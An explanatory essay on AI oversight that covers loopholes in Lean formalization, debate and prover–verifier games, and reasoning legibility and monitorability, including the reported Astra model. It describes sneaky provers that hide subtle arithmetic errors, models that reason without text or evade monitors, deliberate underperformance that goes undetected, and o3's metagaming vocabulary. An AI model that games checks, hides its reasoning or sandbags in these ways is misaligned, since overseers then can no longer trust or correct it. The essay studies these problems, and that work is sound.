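Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes "p and q add up to n" in Lean as

p + q − n = 0.

This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero returns 0. With p = q = 3 and n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 = 0. The pair (3, 3) therefore meets the condition for every even number from 6 up, and the conjecture as formalized becomes trivial to prove.

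In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) built a deliberately misleading statement on this quirk. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. The pair (3, 3) gave the correct sum for only one of 999,998 even numbers.

A mistake in formalizing a theorem will stop the proof if it makes the statement false, but not if it makes the statement too easy to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the first kind with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it has no valid proof. An honest mathematician may make either kind of mistake, but a system whose goal is to have its work accepted has a reason to prefer mistakes that make the statement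 easier to prove.

The Fermat example takes two lines, and anyone competent in Lean can spot the error, but other statements are much longer. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently rests on over 10,000 lines of definitions that are missing from Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence against accidental errors, but it is weak evidence if the prover chose the definitions itself.

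Sometimes the certificate is for a different claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system translating an argument into Lean can repair or replace steps until the kernel accepts the result. The check then establishes the theorem but does not support the explanation people read. If an oversight protocol has a machine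 check the formal proof and a person read an English account of it, the person may learn reasons that play no part in the proof unless somebody also compares the two.

### Models that prove their own answers

The proof checker Lean can check a proof from any source. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed training a model to prove each of its answers to a verifier fixed in advance. They called such a model self-proving and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove that its answer was correct.

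Take 462 and 1,071, whose greatest common divisor is 21. The model can back up this answer with two more numbers, 7 and −3, because

7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21.

The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 21 divides both 462 and 1,071. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The verifier never has to search for a divisor, and it exchanges no words with the model.

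According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the method is sound for every input and every prover, up to a small chance of error, but complete only on average over the inputs the model is likely to receive. It is safer for soundness to be the stronger guarantee, because a failed proof means losing a useful answer rather than accepting a false one. In the game Kirchner and colleagues used for training, by contrast, soundness depended on how well the small verifier had learned to spot errors.

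This approach requires an existing proof system for the task. Such systems exist for finding common divisors and for many other computations with an exact definition. The approach doesn't help when the correct answer depends on what a person would think of it.

### Human judgement at a few points

Whether a clause in a legal contract protects the client is a matter of judgement, and a small error can be costly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The paper models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a piece of text and returns yes or no. The best-known theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation uses such an oracle, but checking is still possible if two provers compete.

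Suppose a law firm has written instructions for approving a contract. Most steps are routine, such as finding the next clause, looking up the terms it uses and recording a verdict. Others require a human opinion on whether the clause is acceptable. The debaters narrow their dispute to one step, as in any debate about a long computation. A program can check that step if it is routine, and a person answers if it requires an opinion.

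For a procedure that takes T steps and S units of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

- the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps;
- the judge's program needs on the order of S log T steps;
- the number of questions for the person stays constant, however large T becomes.

"Doubly efficient" refers to the first two limits. Unlike in the PSPACE theorem, the honest debater does little more work than the procedure requires, and it still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It wins every time if human answers are consistent. If they vary at random, under suitable assumptions it wins more often than not, and the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority result.

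The human judge has to understand the question at the disputed step, and that question must contain everything relevant to the answer. If clause 212 uses a term defined in clause 3, the judge needs to see both. The scheme works poorly for judgements that depend on the whole document, because the judge's effort grows with the length of each question.

The models' reasoning must be readable too, not only the final question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the models must be able to produce natural-language reasoning that people could have judged through careful analysis, which they call a key requirement and limitation. Any step might be disputed, so every step must be in a form that a program or a person could check. The debaters also need to predict how people would answer the oracle's questions, since the debaters work through the whole procedure and the person answers only a few. The scheme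 assumes that they learn this in pre-training and learn more through practice debates. It also assumes that the honest side can find the faulty step, which fails for obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard to locate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a Lean proof of their main theorem for variable human judgements. Lean's proof checker can confirm that the honest side wins the game as they define it, but not that real people behave like the oracle that represents human judgement in the theorem.

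*How to Avoid Debate* asks whether one prover is enough even when the computation consults people. In general it is not, because the outcome may depend on every answer, and the judge would then have to check them all. One prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the human answers would not change the outcome. In the most efficient version, which assumes a cheating prover has limited computing power, the number of questions for people grows in proportion to 1/ε. Tolerating 1% wrong answers would therefore take some fixed multiple of 100 questions.

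Requiring robustness makes sense for a survey of opinions about a design, but not for a contract that a single clause can ruin. If the rule is "approve only if every clause is acceptable", one changed answer can reverse the outcome, and spot checks will probably miss the bad clause. A second debater who knows where the clause is can point to it. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question. This protects against mistaken answers about a clause, but only if someone is looking at the right clause.

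### How far can formalisation spread?

Forecasts of slow progress in this area have a poor record. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from taking one of his papers, filling in the details and verifying the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he concedes that in less than five years AI models had gone further and were finding the proofs themselves. That October, Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explained why theorems about classes of computational problems are hard to formalise. For example, a simple combination of fast computations is still fast, which Fortnow had thought too obvious to mention in an earlier post, but this step becomes very complicated in Lean. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a major theorem of this type, and Fortnow added a note suggesting that readers might ignore the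 whole post.

Those who expect formalisation to spread can also point to the new Lean kernel, which is working software with an important property that AI proved. Libraries grow too, so a statement that takes 10,000 lines of definitions today may take one line once experts have vetted those definitions and added them to Mathlib. Tax rules, building codes and access permissions already resemble formal rules, and if formalisation becomes easier, a kernel could check proofs about many of them.

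The sceptics' strongest argument is that an algorithm cannot always determine what a text means. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder, in a precise sense, than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This is a worst-case result, and people and AI systems resolve most everyday ambiguities well enough. But it holds even for mathematics, where writers try hard to be exact. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that laws and contracts refer to things in the real world, and that in the worst case a court must decide what they mean.

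The claim that a company's report is not misleading is hard to formalise. A program could check that every figure matches the accounts, but accurate figures can still mislead. For example, a report might truthfully say that sales have risen by 10% since March, when March was the worst month in five years. A new rule could require comparisons with the same month a year earlier, but the writer could then choose a different flattering figure. Each rule catches a known trick, and an AI system trained to satisfy the rules would have an incentive to find another. Whether a plan is wise is even harder to formalise because, like the choice between two transit designs, it depends on what people value.

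The evidence from 2026 supports the optimists more on proofs than on statements. Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anyone could prove it, and experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib. AI has greatly reduced the effort needed for the remaining work. It may do the same for the routine steps in a contract review, leaving people to answer only the questions that call for judgement. But there is no agreed statement of what makes a plan wise or a report misleading for a kernel to check a proof against, and people would have to argue about any proposed definition in ordinary language.

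## How are models trained to be legible, and what does the training rely on?

When no program can check an answer, people have to read the argument for it. Developers can train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check, and in the main experiment so far, people found those solutions easier to check too. The experiment shows that training can keep a model's writing readable while the model gets better at a task. But the models had already learned to write from human text, so the experiment does not show that the same training would produce readable writing in a system that never learned a human language.

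### The verifier goes first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover–verifier game. In this version, the prover always argues for "yes", whatever the truth, and the verifier tries to answer correctly. The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, its best option is to send messages that reveal nothing, because the verifier would use any information in them against it. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, its best option is a test that only true claims can pass, and the prover then does best by passing that test whenever it can.

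One of their experiments used images of ten by ten pixels. The verifier had to decide whether an image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could look at only part of the image. The prover sent it a few numbers, which had no meaning at first but came to represent the plus sign's position during training. When there was no such sign, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it.

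Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. About 99% of its "yes" answers were still correct, compared with 0% for a verifier trained with an always-helpful prover.

### Rewards and rounds

Kirchner and colleagues adapted this game for language models by giving the prover its helpful and sneaky roles. In their theory, the verifier earns most when it scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect one 0. The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score v and on whether the solution suits the prover's role. If a helpful solution is correct or a sneaky one is incorrect, q = 1; otherwise q = 0. The reward has to meet two conditions:

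- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any two scores, so a solution that suits the role always earns more than one that does not.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that suit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that the players reach a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness hold. In such an equilibrium, the verifier's strategy is the best available, given that the prover will respond to it as well as possible. The idea behind the proof is that if some incorrect solution could score above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would lose reward, so the verifier should have chosen a stricter test.

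The theorem assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that a prover can follow any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models can follow only some of these rules, and they choose their words partly at random. Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium.

The theorem does not involve people or words either. A solution can be any kind of object, and soundness holds only for one particular verifier. In this sense, the Lean code behind the Riemann proof is legible to Lean's kernel, although nobody could read all of it.

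In practice, Kirchner and colleagues train the models in rounds:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and, in later rounds, from earlier rounds' provers as well. Half are correct.
2. The prover also starts from its original weights. A prompt assigns it one of the two roles at random, and it learns to write solutions that earn a high reward from the current verifier.
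3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start the next round.

Nothing else carries over from one round to the next.

The most effective reward compares several solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the average score from each solution's score and gives a flat penalty of −1 to any solution that is not above average. The invented scores below show how this works.

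| Solution | Correct? | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| B | No | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| C | Yes | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | No | −4 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover earns no more for the correct solution C than for the incorrect solution D, which breaks the theorem's first condition. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritises whether a solution suits the prover's role, as the theorem requires, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier recognise the sneaky prover's style without learning to find its mistakes. With the more effective reward, a small classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

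### Forty-five seconds per solution

The researchers took grade-school maths problems from a standard collection and added 100,000 examples generated by ChatGPT. All the models were from the GPT-4 family. For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained another prover without a verifier, only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

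The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of training, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution, and collected about 16,000 judgements. The contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions. They were slower and less accurate with the correctness-only prover's solutions, especially on problems that the prover often got wrong, where checking matters most.

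With the helpful prover, the contractors became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end they could judge its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

There is less evidence about whether people can resist deception. In a pilot study, ten people had one minute to judge each sneaky solution, and their accuracy fell in later rounds. They worked through the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed.

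The solutions make the fall plausible. An early sneaky answer to a question about lemonade sales discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" at length. A later one concerns two flatmates who are splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and gets $100 per flatmate. The only mistake is the division, which should give 2.875, so the flatmates need three gallons and owe $75 each.

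Checkability training gives the verifier, but not people, practice against such tricks. If a deployed model behaved like the sneaky prover, a human reader might do worse after the training than before it. People would need the trained verifier's help, or some other reason to believe the model was playing the helpful role.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the correctness-only prover, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. They found a wider gap in a similar comparison with much smaller models, 22.3% against 57.0%.

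The legibility tax may not have to be this large. Kim and Lee suggest that a main cause may have been that the prover had no separate space for its working. They avoided nearly all of the tax by having a second model rewrite finished solutions, though they did not test whether people found the rewritten versions easier to check.

### How weak can the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the computing power used to pre-train the verifier.

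| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced a weak prover with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover needed longer to find convincing errors |
| Equal | The prover was accurate but its legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a question about people's ages opened with a long series of promises to introduce "useful notations", then added up the ages in dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the mathematics at all, so the prover has no incentive to get it right. When the verifier is as strong as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues suspect both effects are real, but can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed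 them.

The lower limit matters most for human judges, because developers can use a larger verifier as provers improve but can't scale up the abilities of human readers in the same way.

### Where did the legibility come from?

Much of the set-up favoured readable English from the start. The prover had been trained on human text, then lightly trained further on mathematics, including proofs written by people. It was prompted to explain every step so the user would understand. During training, a small penalty discouraged it from moving far from the starting model. The verifier belonged to the same model family and had been trained on the same kind of text.

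The correctness-only prover had the same starting point and the same penalty, but its solutions still became unintelligible. Much of the helpful prover's readability therefore came from training with the verifier. But the verifier had learned to judge solutions from examples in a human style. It may have given strange solutions low scores because they hid errors, or only because they differed from those examples. Low scores for either reason would have kept the helpful prover's solutions close to ordinary mathematical English.

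Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training without the extra mathematics and saw similar dynamics, which suggests that the mathematical examples were less important. But the models were still language models, which already had a readable style. To test whether the game can create legibility, researchers would have to start with a system that has no such style.

The experiment with plus signs comes closer to this, because its messages began without any meaning. People can follow the code that emerged mainly because of how the researchers built the verifier. Its network examined selected patches of the image, so the researchers could plot which patches it examined, and anyone can see whether a patch contains a plus sign. Anil and colleagues suggest that verifiers "aligned with human perception" could lead provers to produce proofs that people can interpret. For an argument about a contract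 or a plan, the closest available equivalent is a model trained on human writing.

### Why might people agree with a small verifier?

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people. One possible reason is that some solutions are easier for any limited reader, for instance because they take short steps and leave nothing out. Another is that small models and people learned the same language, so similar explanations are familiar to both, and both fail to follow a solution at similar points. Either reason would produce the results that Kirchner and colleagues found.

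In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models progressively longer openings from the reasoning of twelve stronger models, and measured how often the small models could then solve the problem. Ranking the stronger models by how much their reasoning helped gave largely the same order for both small models, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. But both small models are language models, so this agreement could reflect a shared language as easily as a general kind of clarity.

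A better test would remove human language from the training. Researchers could train a prover and a verifier from scratch on arithmetic written in an invented notation, then run the same rounds of checkability training. They would teach volunteers the notation and ask them to judge solutions from each round under a time limit. A second version would use a verifier also trained on human text.

If the volunteers improved over the rounds in both versions, a limited reader would be enough to create some legibility. If they improved only in the second version, shared language would probably explain the original transfer. The notation would need to allow many ways of writing the same solution so that the prover could develop its own habits. Even then, the researchers would have designed the notation for human readers, so success would not guarantee that people could learn a code that a system had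 developed on its own.

### Does reasoning become less readable during training?

Since 2024, reinforcement learning on final answers has become a standard part of training, so the correctness-only prover looks more like normal practice than a baseline. A reward for correct answers does not require the words between the question and the answer to mean anything. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought.

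How much readability suffers depends on the task. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small open model separately on 40 tasks. They deleted the final answer from its reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once from the reasoning alone. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two answers matched. Reasoning can pass this test with steps missing, but sufficiency still fell on 17 of the 40 tasks.

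On geometry problems, training tended to produce explicit calculations that another model could follow. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan, apparently because it had learned shortcuts that made the written steps unnecessary. A model trained to answer directly did about as well or better on tasks where the reasoning ended up uninformative. Sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

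These results support the view that the starting text matters. Tasks with clear reasoning before training tended to have clear reasoning afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62. Yu and colleagues also raised sufficiency substantially by adding a little supervised training on good examples of reasoning before the reinforcement learning. An extra reward for sufficient reasoning also raised it substantially, without reducing accuracy. The legibility tax is therefore not fixed, although this reward is easier to satisfy than the objective in Kirchner and colleagues' game, which also trains an adversary to fool the verifier.

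Other work also finds that greater accuracy does not always come with better reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning made solutions more accurate without making the reasoning more valid. Among the twelve models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped small models less, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first despite being among the most accurate. Because this study compared finished models, it cannot show whether training for accuracy caused the differences in helpfulness.

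Words can also change their meaning while the sentences around them remain readable. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" became more common and increasingly referred to whatever was monitoring or grading the model, outside the situation described in the task. Spotting these terms took extensive manual review. A judge who took "scoreboard" in its usual sense could still read the text but would misunderstand how the model was using the word.

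Reinforcement learning can reward gibberish. According to *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model, gibberish usually receives less reward and becomes rarer early in training, but it can return later if some attempts containing it succeed.

Some odd-looking reasoning may come from human text rather than a new code. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and abbreviates names as its reasoning goes on, and the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that it is imitating people's hurried notes. DeepSeek penalises long reasoning, which could encourage an efficient private shorthand, but the abbreviations can take more tokens, the units in which models process text, than the full words. "Dog" takes one token, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens and would have taken 89 with the words written out. The model also sometimes wrote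 a Chinese character that made no sense but sounded like the right one, a typical slip for someone typing on a phonetic keyboard.

In the comments, researchers disagree about whether drift is the default. Some think reinforcement learning on answers will change what words mean unless developers intervene, and that a model whose reasoning is unusually tidy is a sign that they did. Others think a good starting point is enough to keep the reasoning readable, and they regard o3, which produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", as an outlier. Companies rarely disclose enough about their training to settle this. Yu and colleagues' experiments, where the training is known, give each side some support, because reasoning that started out clear often stayed clear, but rewarding answers alone did not reliably keep it that way.

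Their two remedies also depend on language. Supervised training needs good examples of written reasoning, and the extra reward needs a reader that can understand what the model writes. A developer whose system had never learned a human language would have to find a substitute for both.

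## Are current models ceasing to reason in readable text, and does it matter here?

Frontier models still write out their reasoning on the hardest problems, but in 2026 they learned to do much more reasoning without writing it out, and what they did write became a less reliable guide to their behaviour. They still give the judge fluent English, so debate, amplification and prover–verifier games keep the messages they were designed around. But because the models' private computation has changed, developers are losing a way to check that the systems taking part in a protocol are really trying.

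### How a model can reason without words

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a series of layers that each adjust it. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. It then feeds that token back in as input to pick the next one.

Each layer can also look up vectors that the layer below produced for earlier tokens, so the model can carry forward a good deal of information without writing it down. But when every operation needs the result of the one before, each has to happen in a later layer, and the model eventually runs out of layers. To continue, it has to pick a token and start again from the first layer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why people can monitor models by reading their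 reasoning. One is that, because of this limit, a transformer has to write things out when a task is difficult. The other is that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

Latent reasoning lets a model continue reasoning without writing tokens. In Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds the vector from its top layer straight back in as the next input (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*). It can repeat this many times before it writes a word.

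Recurrent depth repeats computation within a single step. The vector passes through the same block of layers several times, so the model computes f(f(f(h))) instead of f(h), where f is the block and h is the vector. This adds computation but no new parameters. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. The model still has to pick a token at the end of every step.

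An invented model with 60 layers shows how far apart the two methods are.

| Design | Longest chain of layers between two written tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 60 |
| Recurrent depth, with the middle 20 layers run three times | 20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 |
| Coconut, with 100 passes before the next word | 100 × 60 = 6,000 |

Redwood Research proposes a measure of this kind, called opaque serial depth. Developers could work it out before training from the architecture, training recipe and planned deployment. It measures how much room a model has for unwritten reasoning but not how well the model uses it, so Redwood Research recommends also testing what models can do without writing and how well monitors catch them.

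### How much fits through one word?

Supporters of latent reasoning also argue that words carry too little information. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all tokens were equally likely. A token the model had given a probability of one half conveys one bit. A vector of 8,192 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 131,072 bits, nearly 7,900 times the token's maximum.

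The usable difference is smaller, because tiny changes to the numbers usually don't affect what the model does next, and training has to teach the model to use the capacity that remains. If each number carried one useful bit, the vector would hold as much information as about 490 tokens at their maximum. Ordinary transformers can also look up earlier vectors, so the token limits only the information that returns to the first layer.

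In their survey of the field, *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most tokens in a long chain of thought keep the prose grammatical and on topic but contribute little to the logic. They also say that models lose time converting vectors into words at every step and producing the words one at a time. These are fair points about efficiency, but the extra words also help a human reader, who can use a restated premise or a "therefore" to notice that a step doesn't follow.

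### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". The looped model in the table would also be within a factor of two of the ordinary one, but the Coconut model would be far outside that range. GPT-4, from 2023, could do little in one step, so Hashim takes the figure to mean that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Outsiders would find his answer hard to check because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 doesn't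 give the model's number of layers.

Several experts interviewed for *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

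### What the measurements show

OpenAI published its own tests two days after the report, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In these tests, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about the first model's behavior, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. If the two are multiplied, a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. OpenAI compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

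| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| The chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Generally lower |

Most of the gap in the top row arose because Astra's reasoning was more often short or empty and left out the evidence the monitor needed. In two of the test settings, however, the gap remained when both models wrote equally long reasoning. In those settings, the researchers had changed something about the task, and the change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

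The middle row matters more for oversight protocols because final outputs are public messages. Some of Astra's advantage in that row comes from quirks of the tests, but in two settings its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement. In one of those settings, a set of health questions, Astra's chain of thought had become less informative, so a model's public messages can reveal more about what influenced it even as its private text reveals less.

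Astra also has more control over what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI tests this by giving the model instructions about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described low scores on such tests as good news for monitoring.

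When OpenAI instructed the models to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. But in one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor with access to both reasoning and actions missed almost no sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so it should still leave a readable trace on tasks that require long reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found a similar trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from AISI's tests.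 Without writing any working, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models had been instructed to do this, and AISI gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

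In July 2026, Baherwani and colleagues ran a simpler test for unwritten reasoning. They had 13 frontier models answer questions immediately, with or without a fixed run of irrelevant tokens before the answer. The tokens were the same for every question, so they contained no information about it. Many models did better with them, by up to 13 percentage points on simple tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 also satisfied a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task.

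The tasks are artificial, and Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that the method would get past a monitor in a realistic case. Extra tokens let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't increase the number of layers it can use in sequence. In one setting, the benefit remained even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so the model could not have been using those positions to work on it. The study is good evidence that text can be an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, but weak evidence about how much a model could conceal.

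### Architecture or general ability?

Pachocki has said that monitoring may become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published after Astra's release, gives three. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pre-training, the initial learning from large amounts of data, makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

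*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, links the ability to reason without text to lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's ability to control its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

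The same study also lists "some architectural changes" among the things that improve reasoning without text. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this doesn't rule out that looping helped Astra do more without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects evidence on the link with perplexity, argues that better pre-training reliably increases the ability to reason without text and that changes in architecture can add to it.

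Looping and greater general ability could both have contributed, but general ability probably accounts for more of the change. If Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, looping is unlikely to explain all of a nearly sevenfold increase in the length of problem it can solve without writing. However, the minutes a student needs for a problem are a poor guide to the steps of computation a model needs. OpenAI could measure the effect of looping by training two models, one with loops and one without, on the same data with the same computing power, and comparing what each can do without text. If general ability is the main cause, an agreement to avoid recurrent depth would slow the decline but not stop it.

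### What each protocol keeps and loses

The judge in a debate doesn't need to read the debaters' private reasoning. Astra can still state a position, attack its opponent's and narrow the dispute to a leaf claim, which the judge can still check. But losing readable reasoning removes evidence about the debaters' effort. Buhl and colleagues' safety argument requires evidence that debaters are not holding back winning strategies during training. If both debaters know of a harmful clause in a contract and neither mentions it, the transcript looks the same as one from a debate about a good contract.

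OpenAI describes the same difficulty outside debate. It is hard to tell from a model's actions alone whether it is deliberately underperforming or lacks the ability, and its chain of thought can help show which. But Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without monitors noticing. Debate offers some protection because a debater can win by mentioning what its opponent left out, but this fails if both hold back. Irving and colleagues' idea of showing each debater the other's activations doesn't depend on written reasoning, but the debater or a decoding tool would have to be able to interpret them.

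In amplification, the subquestions and subanswers remain readable. Christiano and colleagues always expected the trained model to reach answers in its own way, so the protocol can accept latent reasoning inside each copy. But if a more capable copy can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, the person may be tempted to ask for the whole solution instead of dividing the problem into ten parts. That saves time but gives the person nine fewer chances to notice something wrong.

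A more serious problem would arise if the copies exchanged vectors instead of sentences. Yu, Chen and colleagues list communication between AI agents among the uses of latent space, because the agents then don't have to convert everything into words and back. An engineer could speed up amplification by having copies pass their vectors straight to the copy that combines the results. Latent reasoning would then have replaced a public message, and the protocol would no longer work as designed, because the person couldn't read the subanswers or decide how to weigh them.

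Prover–verifier games would probably lose the least if models stopped reasoning in readable text. Kim and Lee already have one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the verifier, so the solver could reason in vectors. In Kirchner and colleagues' original version, the working and the solution were the same text. A model that no longer needed to write out its working would write the solution after reaching its answer, to justify it.

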